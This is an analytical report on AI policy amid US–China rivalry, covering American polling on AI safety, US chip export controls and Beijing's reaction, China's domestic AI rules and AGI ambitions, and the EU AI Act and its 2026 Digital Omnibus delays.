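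Voters are less supportive of caution when a question emphasises falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, asked whether the greater risk to American safety was rapid AI development at home or the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI. A plurality chose the second, but only a minority favoured rapid development.

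Some polls come from groups with an interest in the answer. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens, commissioned a survey in March 2026. It found that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that it is important for America to lead China in technology. Jones (2026) reports the result in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, an article for the news site Semafor, but does not give the sample size or the questions, so it deserves less weight than Pew's or Gallup's results. The survey also compares the popularity of separate ideas, which doesn't show what people would give up for either.

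Two more polls date from September 2026, the month Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, but that most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These views are compatible only if the United States can slow down and still outpace China, for instance because China slows down too.

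*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey from the same month by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half thought the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue.

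Republicans and Democrats differ more on how much they value an American lead in AI than on whether they want rules. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans called American leadership extremely or very important, against 34 per cent of Democrats. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats wanted to keep safety rules even if AI development slowed. Most voters in both parties therefore seem to accept that China is a serious competitor, but not that this is a reason for weak regulation.

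### What Americans believe about China, and whom they trust

Americans tend to overestimate China's AI capability. In Pew's June survey, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent said the United States was, and a third were not sure. Model tests show an American lead of several months. The same mistake is common abroad. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries thought China was ahead.

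Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 per cent against 30), but they placed less importance on an American lead. This party-level difference is evidence against fear of being behind as the main reason for wanting to lead, since that fear should make people who think China is ahead care most about leadership.

In the Gallup survey, 87 per cent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, though the question was not specifically about China.

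Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that only 13 per cent of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, while 76 per cent did not. Americans trusted their own country (44 per cent) about as much as the European Union (43 per cent). Across the 25 countries surveyed, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

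Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China on whom people trusted to govern AI. In both countries, respondents trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between. People who saw AI as beneficial and supported international cooperation trusted most of these actors more, including the rival government. Li suggests that emphasising shared benefits might help build trust, but trusting people may simply be more inclined to support cooperation.

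Such low trust makes it harder for either government to convince its public that the other will keep a promise. An agreement is still possible, because inspections would let each side rely less on trust. Someone who doubts that China will regulate AI effectively could also still expect it to keep an agreement that serves its own interests.

Many Americans might prefer someone other than a rival government to oversee AI. In the Gallup survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found that people wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to have more say over AI development than technology companies. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, 42 per cent chose working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries,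 19 per cent chose a smaller group of close allies and 14 per cent chose working alone.

### Whether officials listen

Opinion polls cannot show whether officials act on voters' views. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, quoted by Transformer, describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, the China argument can succeed with officials even when most voters reject it.

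The Senate's rejection of a ban on state AI laws in July 2025 matched the polls. Trump's order against those laws in December did not, and Fox News found that same month that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach. Public opinion cannot explain both decisions. Officials may also ignore a view that people hold but do not vote on, and most of these polls did not ask how much AI would affect anyone's vote. A better test of whether public opinion influences legislators would be to show poll results to a random half of a legislature and compare how the two halves later vote.

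## China's rules and its reading of American intentions

Just as American debates about AI question China's intentions, Chinese officials have to judge the intentions of the United States. Much of their evidence comes from American export controls on chips, which ban or require licenses for sales abroad of the advanced processors used to train and run AI models. The US government says the controls protect against military threats, while the Chinese government calls them an attempt to hold back China's development.

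### What the chip controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the main ones:

- Exporters needed a licence to sell China certain advanced chips, computers containing those chips, or goods for a Chinese supercomputer.
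- They also needed one to supply Chinese factories that made chips above a set level of sophistication, such as logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below. BIS would normally refuse if the factory was Chinese-owned.
- Americans could not help such factories develop or produce chips without a licence.
- Some of the restrictions also covered chips from outside the United States.

BIS gave mainly military reasons. It said China used these chips to produce advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser had described a wider aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He spoke of a competitor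 "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and willing to spend almost without limit.

These aims call for different rules. A control aimed only at weapons could exempt civilian buyers if there were a reliable way to tell them apart from the army, but one aimed at the largest possible lead has to cover them, because civilian progress narrows the lead too.

American policy has since moved in both directions. The table draws mainly on accounts by two law firms, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

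| Date | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More chips and more countries covered | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some trained models | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
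| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and for exports to five more countries | Tighter |

Before January 2026, BIS by default refused applications to sell chips like the H200 to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Trump reversed this in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) also requires sellers to show that the exports will not reduce supply for American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chip.

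The official justification was that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. He and Sullivan disagreed about how China would respond to being denied chips.

The November 2026 rule dealt with a different problem, which was that Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but seemed free to rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, or linked group of them, that provides more than 12 million units of processing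 performance to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The limit would be about 570 of the most powerful chips that BIS will now consider allowing to be sold to China, which have a performance of just under 21,000 units each.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, though it did not say so clearly at the time. Morrison Foerster thinks some of these claims about past deals could be challenged.

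### Why Beijing calls the controls containment

China's public response has hardly changed in four years. The day after the 2022 announcement, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony", The Independent reported. Experts in the state newspaper China Daily described a systematic push to contain China's rise in technology. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping told industry leaders that Western countries, led by the United States, were pursuing the "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Bangkok Post's *Xi decries US-led ‘suppression’ of China* calls this a rare direct criticism. In the same speech Xi urged private companies to become more self-reliant.

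Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the November rule by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

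Statements like these are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe, because a government that thought the controls were purely defensive would still have reason to complain about them. But Chinese officials did not need to guess at hidden motives, because Americans had described the aim in similar terms. The Washington think tank CSIS concluded in *Seismic Shift* that the 2022 measures were intended to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's development of these capabilities. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, welcomed the 2026 rule by calling China "our foremost enemy" and saying the rule would protect America's lead in the AI race (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

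The dispute therefore looks more like the kind of spiral Van Evera identified than a misunderstanding. In such a spiral, a state knows that its security measures harm another and takes them anyway. Better explanations from Washington would do little to change Beijing's view. An American official could answer that the harm is justified because China's armed forces would use the chips, which may be right but gives Beijing no reason to feel safer.

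Still, American policy has been less consistent than the word "containment" suggests, since a government determined to freeze Chinese AI would not have offered to sell China H200s. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, uses the phrase "technological containment" but thinks domestic political pressure and struggles between departments were driving it. Members of Congress had criticized the Commerce Department for letting chips reach China, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy under Biden, also saw a domestic cause. He linked the rule to the resignation of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, a week earlier in a scandal that reportedly involved Chinese intelligence. China rejects that report.

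If Chen and Doshi are right, the timing of the rule is poor evidence that American hostility had suddenly increased. Officials who read it that way would be making the error Jervis warned about, which is to attribute an unwelcome act to a rival's motives when the rival's situation explains it better.

Chinese officials have also begun to question whether the United States keeps its promises, just as some American officials doubt China's. Both ministries said the November rule went against understandings between the two sides, though neither named a specific commitment it had broken. The commerce ministry mentioned the two presidents, who had agreed on an AI dialogue only two months before.

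Bargaining has sometimes worked. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own, and in October China announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side suspended its measure, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* explains. This suggests that mutual restraint is possible, but Beijing may also have learned that retaliation works, which fits the deterrence model rather than the spiral model.

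### What China regulates at home

Many American politicians assume that China will not restrain its own AI companies, which Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology researcher at the Asia Society, considers one of the biggest misunderstandings in the debate. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, an interview by Lindsay, he says that China regulates AI more than Europe does and that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has checked 700 or 800 models before release. He adds that developers are liable for harm their models cause, but does not cite a law or a case.

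The best-known rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must prevent content that threatens the state or national unity, and must respect copyright and personal data. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment.

Competition with the United States does not explain these duties well. The Communist Party censored the Chinese internet long before ChatGPT existed, and a chatbot that criticised Party leaders would be a problem for it whichever country led in AI.

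Competition may explain why the final text was milder than the first draft. In April 2023 the regulator proposed that providers should guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final text, in July, only required them to take effective steps to improve it, and exempted organisations that did not offer their AI to the public. American companies were well ahead at the time, so Beijing had reason to avoid slowing its own. But China's economy was also weak, and no developer could have guaranteed the accuracy of billions of web pages, so the regulator might have softened the draft even if China had been in the lead.

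China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible marks on AI-generated content and hidden marks in the file. They extend a narrower requirement from January 2023. They are obviously meant to limit fraud and rumours, and a government that wants to control information also benefits when the public can recognise fake videos. American policy does not seem to have hastened or delayed them.

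In July 2026 China brought in rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions. Graylin says that officials consider artificial girlfriends and boyfriends unhealthy, and that China has a separate rule against addictive content. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents as the deadline approached. China was therefore willing to restrict products from two of its leading AI developers while it was still behind the United States. But the rules probably weakened its position in frontier AI only slightly, because companion apps contribute little to it.

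China has been slower to write a general AI law. Work on one began in mid-2023, according to a 2025 article by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China. They add that a major Party resolution in 2024 proposed an "AI security oversight system". The State Council listed a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not 2025. Of all the choices described here, this delay is the easiest to connect with rivalry, because a broad law might burden companies that Beijing wants to catch up with American ones. The delay also fits Chinese regulators' usual practice of writing narrow rules quickly and leaving a general law for later.

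Officials may also have relaxed their attitude to open models for competitive reasons. Graylin says the government at first reprimanded Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, for releasing such a good model to everyone, then changed its mind when the release impressed people abroad. He gives no source. If the story is true, international prestige mattered more to Beijing than keeping a valuable technology to itself.

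The most important feature of the 2023 measures for frontier safety may be their exemption for models not offered to the public. A Chinese company that trained a dangerous model only for its own researchers would not have to put it through the assessment for public services. American companies have similar freedom in most states.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

A country could regulate chatbots strictly and still race to build AGI in secret. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a comparable Chinese project. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the country's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority.

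China's main AI policy is the AI Plus initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Transformer points out that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Graylin describes targets of bringing AI into 70 per cent of industry within four or five years and 90 per cent within nine or ten. The State Council's text sets similar percentages for the use of AI agents and smart devices, but with earlier deadlines of 2027 and 2030. Both versions measure how widely people use AI, so China could meet the targets without having the world's most capable model.

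The state has not gathered the country's computing power in one place either. Transformer calls this a necessary condition for a serious state-led attempt to build AGI on the American approach, which relies on ever larger amounts of computing. A single centre would need so much construction and electricity that it would be hard to hide, so the lack of any sign of one is evidence against such an attempt. It is weaker evidence than the lack of Soviet launch sites was in 1960, because a government could connect ordinary data centres, or take them over from companies later.

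Chinese investment is also much lower. Graylin estimates that the United States spends over a trillion dollars a year on AI and China 50 to 80 billion. These are rough spoken figures, but even half the American figure would be more than six times the Chinese one. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. That comparison is less useful because Zhipu is a small company, while Alibaba and ByteDance can fund research from their profits.

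Low spending would be stronger evidence of China's intentions if China were free to spend more. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less capital. American export controls are partly responsible for the chip shortage. China's restraint could therefore reflect limited resources as well as its intentions, and critics of the race story can't assume that Beijing would behave the same way with unlimited chips. Supporters of the controls might even credit them for the lack of a race.

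The evidence that the controls have held China back is mixed. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) argues that decades of American restrictions have failed to slow Chinese technology and may have sped it up. Kulacki also admits that nobody can know what would have happened without them, which makes his claim hard to support. Graylin says the shortage of good chips forced DeepSeek to find cheaper methods. He also describes a very large model that a Chinese food delivery company trained on 50,000 chips from Huawei, China's main chip designer, and he puts the model only a few months behind American ones. If he is right, the controls now restrict China less than they did, though a company that manages with worse chips might have done better with good ones.

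Some evidence points towards a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Graylin thinks only one or two Chinese laboratories have the same mindset as American ones. But one or two may be enough for a race, since the American race also began with a few companies and no government plan. Kulacki reports that an unnamed Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo similarly said that big companies were pursuing AGI but that the idea was not driving Party policy.

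China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that the government has not committed to any approach. Mentioning AGI at all is also a sign of interest, since the AI Plus plan had left it out. The Chinese phrase is ambiguous, however, because it can also mean something closer to "general-purpose AI", with applications in many industries.

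Beijing's drive to make its own chips fits either interpretation. China would need a supply that Washington could not cut off whether it was racing to AGI or only wanted to run AI in its factories. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have bought as many as it could, so China seems to have been willing to give up some speed for independence.

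American companies have also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which here means copying the American companies' models by training on their outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of it in February 2026. Independent confirmation would help, because the accusers compete with these companies and favour policies that would restrain them. If the accusations are true, they show that the Chinese developers are determined to keep up and willing to break another company's terms of use, but not that they are trying to reach AGI first, since copying works only while another company is ahead.

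Alternatively, China may be heading for AGI by a different route. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, believe that true AGI has to act in the physical world. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2025 that Wuhan's wide use of such "embodied" AI offers a path to AGI. On this view, China's focus on robots and factories, which others cite as evidence that it is not racing to AGI, is part of its effort to get there first. The argument is a good reason not to look only for a Chinese copy of OpenAI, but it is difficult to disprove because almost any investment in automation would count in its favour.

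In the best-known warning about what China might do next, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to treat AGI as decisive. DeepSeek offers some precedent for a quick change. Graylin says that the government hardly knew about the company until its models became famous, and officials have since embraced it. A similar change over AGI would require far more money and chips, so other countries would be more likely to notice.

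Many of those who deny that China is racing rely on the same few experts. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, wrote his 2026 paper on the subject with the person who wrote Transformer's article. Still, their main evidence is public, and those who say China is racing have not produced a budget, an order or a building as counterevidence. As of 2026, the evidence suggests that a few Chinese companies want AGI, while the state mainly wants adoption and independence from American suppliers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes China as competing over efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines. China can threaten American sales and perhaps American military power this way without trying to build superintelligence.

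### How American policy affects the argument in China

If the Chinese government has not decided to race, American behaviour could influence its decision. New America researcher Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

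In assurance-game terms, when American officials announce a race, they make it harder for anyone in China to argue that the United States would hold back if China did. Opponents of rules in each country can then support their case with genuine quotations from the other country's officials.

This is one remark from one meeting, reported by a researcher who dislikes the race story. China's labelling rules came into force less than two months after the American plan, and its rules on human-like AI followed in 2026, so the plan did not stop regulation in general. If the plan had an effect, it was probably on limits that would slow frontier development, where being second matters most. China has adopted few such limits, but it also had few before the plan, so their scarcity does not show that the plan had an effect.

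American policy has weakened contacts between safety researchers more directly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. BIS also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts the export of American technology to listed organisations. The United States may have had good security reasons for listing the academy, but doing so gives American officials fewer ways to learn what Chinese researchers think about AGI.

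### China's proposals for global rules

China has offered to help write international rules since October 2023, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In February 2025, leading Chinese AI experts, with government support, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. That July, three days after Trump's Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented China's own action plan in Shanghai. The Chinese plan calls for "global solidarity", common technical standards and AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wants to host in Shanghai.

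Those who take these proposals seriously point out that Chinese leaders have their own reasons to worry about AI. According to Kulacki's Chinese colleague, the government is very concerned about AI's social, cultural and political effects, and Kulacki thinks its leaders may see an advantage in sharing what they have learned about controlling those effects. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see strong interest in China in cooperating on risk, including with the United States. China's domestic rules partly support this view, since a government that spends years checking models clearly thinks AI can do harm. However, the harms that most concern the Party include political dissent, which other countries may not want help preventing.

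American critics see China's proposals as a bid for influence. The Action Plan warned that Chinese companies were shaping international standards on facial recognition and surveillance. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at an event on AI cooperation in 2026, the head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project accused China of running a propaganda campaign to stop Americans building data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", an objection that would apply even to a sincere Chinese proposal.

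China would gain from its plan. Its companies release many of the best open models, and common standards and help for poorer countries would bring them more users. An organisation in Shanghai would give Beijing more influence than it has in groups that exclude it. Li's announcement also came in the week that the United States declared a race, which let China present itself as the cooperative power. These benefits do not show that China's concern about safety is insincere. The United States promoted limits on nuclear weapons that suited its own interests, and those limits could still make both sides safer.

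China's sincerity would be easier to judge if its proposals required it to give something up. A country can easily endorse safety and solidarity without meaning it. Li's plan sets no limit on training frontier models and does not give foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. The Soviet Union was similarly willing to sign a treaty against biological weapons as long as the treaty did not provide for inspections. China might reasonably reply that the United States has not offered such access either, and that a country under export controls has little reason to disclose how it manages without American chips. Either government would give much better evidence of what it wants by offering to open some of its data centres to inspection if the other did the same.

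## The European Union between two rivals

The European Union (EU) has far fewer frontier AI developers than the United States or China, but companies from both countries want to sell to its 450 million people. European leaders hoped to use this market to set global AI rules. In 2019 Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, and Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, called for an AI version of the GDPR, the EU's influential data protection law. The resulting AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission still claims on its *AI Act* page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The EU is probably the government most able to start an upward regulatory race in AI, if any can.

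### How the Brussels effect works

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In a *de facto* effect, companies follow EU rules for products they sell in other countries, even though those countries don't require it. In a *de jure* effect, other governments pass similar laws.

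The *de facto* effect depends on costs. Suppose an American company would earn €100 million a year in the EU before paying €40 million to comply with its rules, so it stays in the market. Selling the compliant version elsewhere would cost the company €10 million a year, less than the €25 million it would spend to maintain a second version, so it sells the compliant version everywhere. If selling the compliant version elsewhere would instead cost €50 million, the company keeps two versions and the European rules have no effect abroad.

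Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the effect to vary. They thought it likely for "high-risk" medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They saw only a modest chance that companies would keep labels on AI-generated content outside the EU. However, a company that tests a model's safety for European regulators has also tested it for users elsewhere.

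A company can also withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation.

### Smuha's race to regulate

Smuha (2021), in *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, argued that competition to develop AI was also producing competition to regulate it. Governments had begun to think that people would use AI more if they trusted it, so good rules could help an industry as well as restrain it. The first country to regulate might gain most:

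1. Country A adopts new requirements, and its companies learn to meet them.
2. Exporters in country B have to meet them too, at a cost that B's purely domestic companies avoid.
3. The exporters lobby their own government to impose the same requirements on everyone.
4. Country B does so, but A has written the rules and A's companies have already adapted.

The third step is the weakest. Exporters could instead ask their government to make A loosen its rules, which is closer to what happened between the United States and the EU.

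Regulatory competition works best when governments can compare each other's rules and quickly change their own, when companies can move cheaply, and when the harm from weak rules stays within the country that made them. Smuha questioned whether AI met these conditions. For instance, a country might not regulate a system it uses only abroad, such as one for cyberattacks. But she also saw a danger in every country adopting the same rules, since a mistake would then affect the whole world and no country would have a better model to learn from.

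At first, governments competed mainly through voluntary guidelines, such as those from the EU and Japan in 2019 and from China in 2021 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). *Competing ambitions regarding the global governance of artificial intelligence* finds that China, the United States and the EU all wanted to present themselves as leaders in AI regulation, but seemed to care less about concrete ideas for coordinating their rules. An upward race can therefore produce more rules without much cooperation.

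### The fear of falling behind

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, published a report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. He warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and American developers had produced about 70 per cent of the main AI models since 2017. Draghi counted around 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators. He criticised the AI Act for placing extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

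Draghi feared American and Chinese capability. His argument did not depend on either country having hostile intentions, because Europe could lose companies and income even to a friendly competitor. He had strong evidence that Europe was behind, but weaker evidence that regulation was the cause. The AI Act was only a month old when his report appeared, so it can't explain a gap that had opened over many years. Older laws such as the GDPR may have contributed, but Draghi also blamed a fragmented European market, a shortage of investors willing to take risks and expensive energy.

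American pressure became more public at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In his speech there, Vice President Vance criticised the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to. Von der Leyen promised to cut red tape and mobilise €200 billion for AI.

On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Its official reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement. The speech can't have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission had prepared its plans beforehand, but the general mood in Paris may have made the proposal easier to abandon.

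Trump went further that August, threatening tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. European companies wanted relief too. In July the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed one.

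### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, or is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable shortly before many of these duties were due to begin.

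| Measure | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
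| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The official reasons for the delay do not include either rival. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), says that member states had been slow to appoint regulators and that technical standards were not ready. Without those standards, a company has no agreed way to show that it is complying. Recital 40 of the final law, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the same explanation. The Commission also wanted to strengthen European competitiveness, and estimated that its proposal could save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs.

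The delay will have a longer effect than the table shows, because a high-risk system that goes on sale before the new deadline doesn't have to comply afterwards unless its design changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030.

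The new bans apply to systems designed to make the forbidden images and to other systems that lack reasonable safeguards and could foreseeably make them. Legislators were responding to the spread of "nudification" apps. In January 2026 the Commission had also opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images linked to its Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

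Enforcement became stronger for general-purpose models. The EU had required their providers to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

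The Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned model security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

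The EU may struggle to check companies' answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Campaigners quoted by Uuk complain that the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves.

### A downward race or a correction

The missing standards were a real problem, and the Omnibus left most of the high-risk requirements in place. Both facts support the Commission's claim that it was correcting a bad timetable. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards or other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as final deadlines. Parliament and the member states made those deadlines the starting dates, which gave companies certainty but meant the duties could not begin sooner if the standards arrived early.

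Late standards explain only part of the Omnibus, which also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI and let more medium-sized companies use simplified paperwork. Instead of a long delay, the EU could have started the duties on time and postponed the fines, as it had done for general-purpose models. Companies would still have faced some legal uncertainty, but they would have had to start complying. Concern about competitiveness probably made European governments more willing to choose the longer delay.

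American pressure explains the result less well. The companies with the most to lose from the rules on general-purpose models are American, yet the EU kept those rules and began to enforce them. It delayed the high-risk duties, which also affect many European manufacturers and employers. In July 2026, the EU also announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". His threats may still make the Commission more cautious about fining an AI developer.

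The Omnibus was therefore partly a correction and partly a limited step in a race to the bottom. It gave up some protection against discrimination and faulty products but barely changed the rules for frontier safety. The economic gain also looks small, since even the Commission's higher estimate of the savings is less than half a per cent of American private investment in AI in 2024. That comparison leaves out any benefit from launching products sooner, but savings on paperwork alone will not close the gap that worried Draghi.

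### Which rules others have copied

Foreign governments have borrowed from the AI Act selectively:

- South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" systems and requires labels on some AI content. However, its maximum fine is only about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.
- Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that, like the AI Act, sorts systems by risk and bans some of them.
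- Canada's bill on "high-impact" AI died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament.
- Japan chose a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no penalties.
- Colorado adopted duties for "high-risk" systems in 2024 but replaced them two years later.

Similar wording does not prove that one government copied another, and South Korean legislators were working on AI bills before the EU finished its law. The delay has also left the EU behind some of the countries it hoped to lead. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems will begin almost two years after South Korea's law took effect. China's labelling rules took effect 11 months before the EU's.

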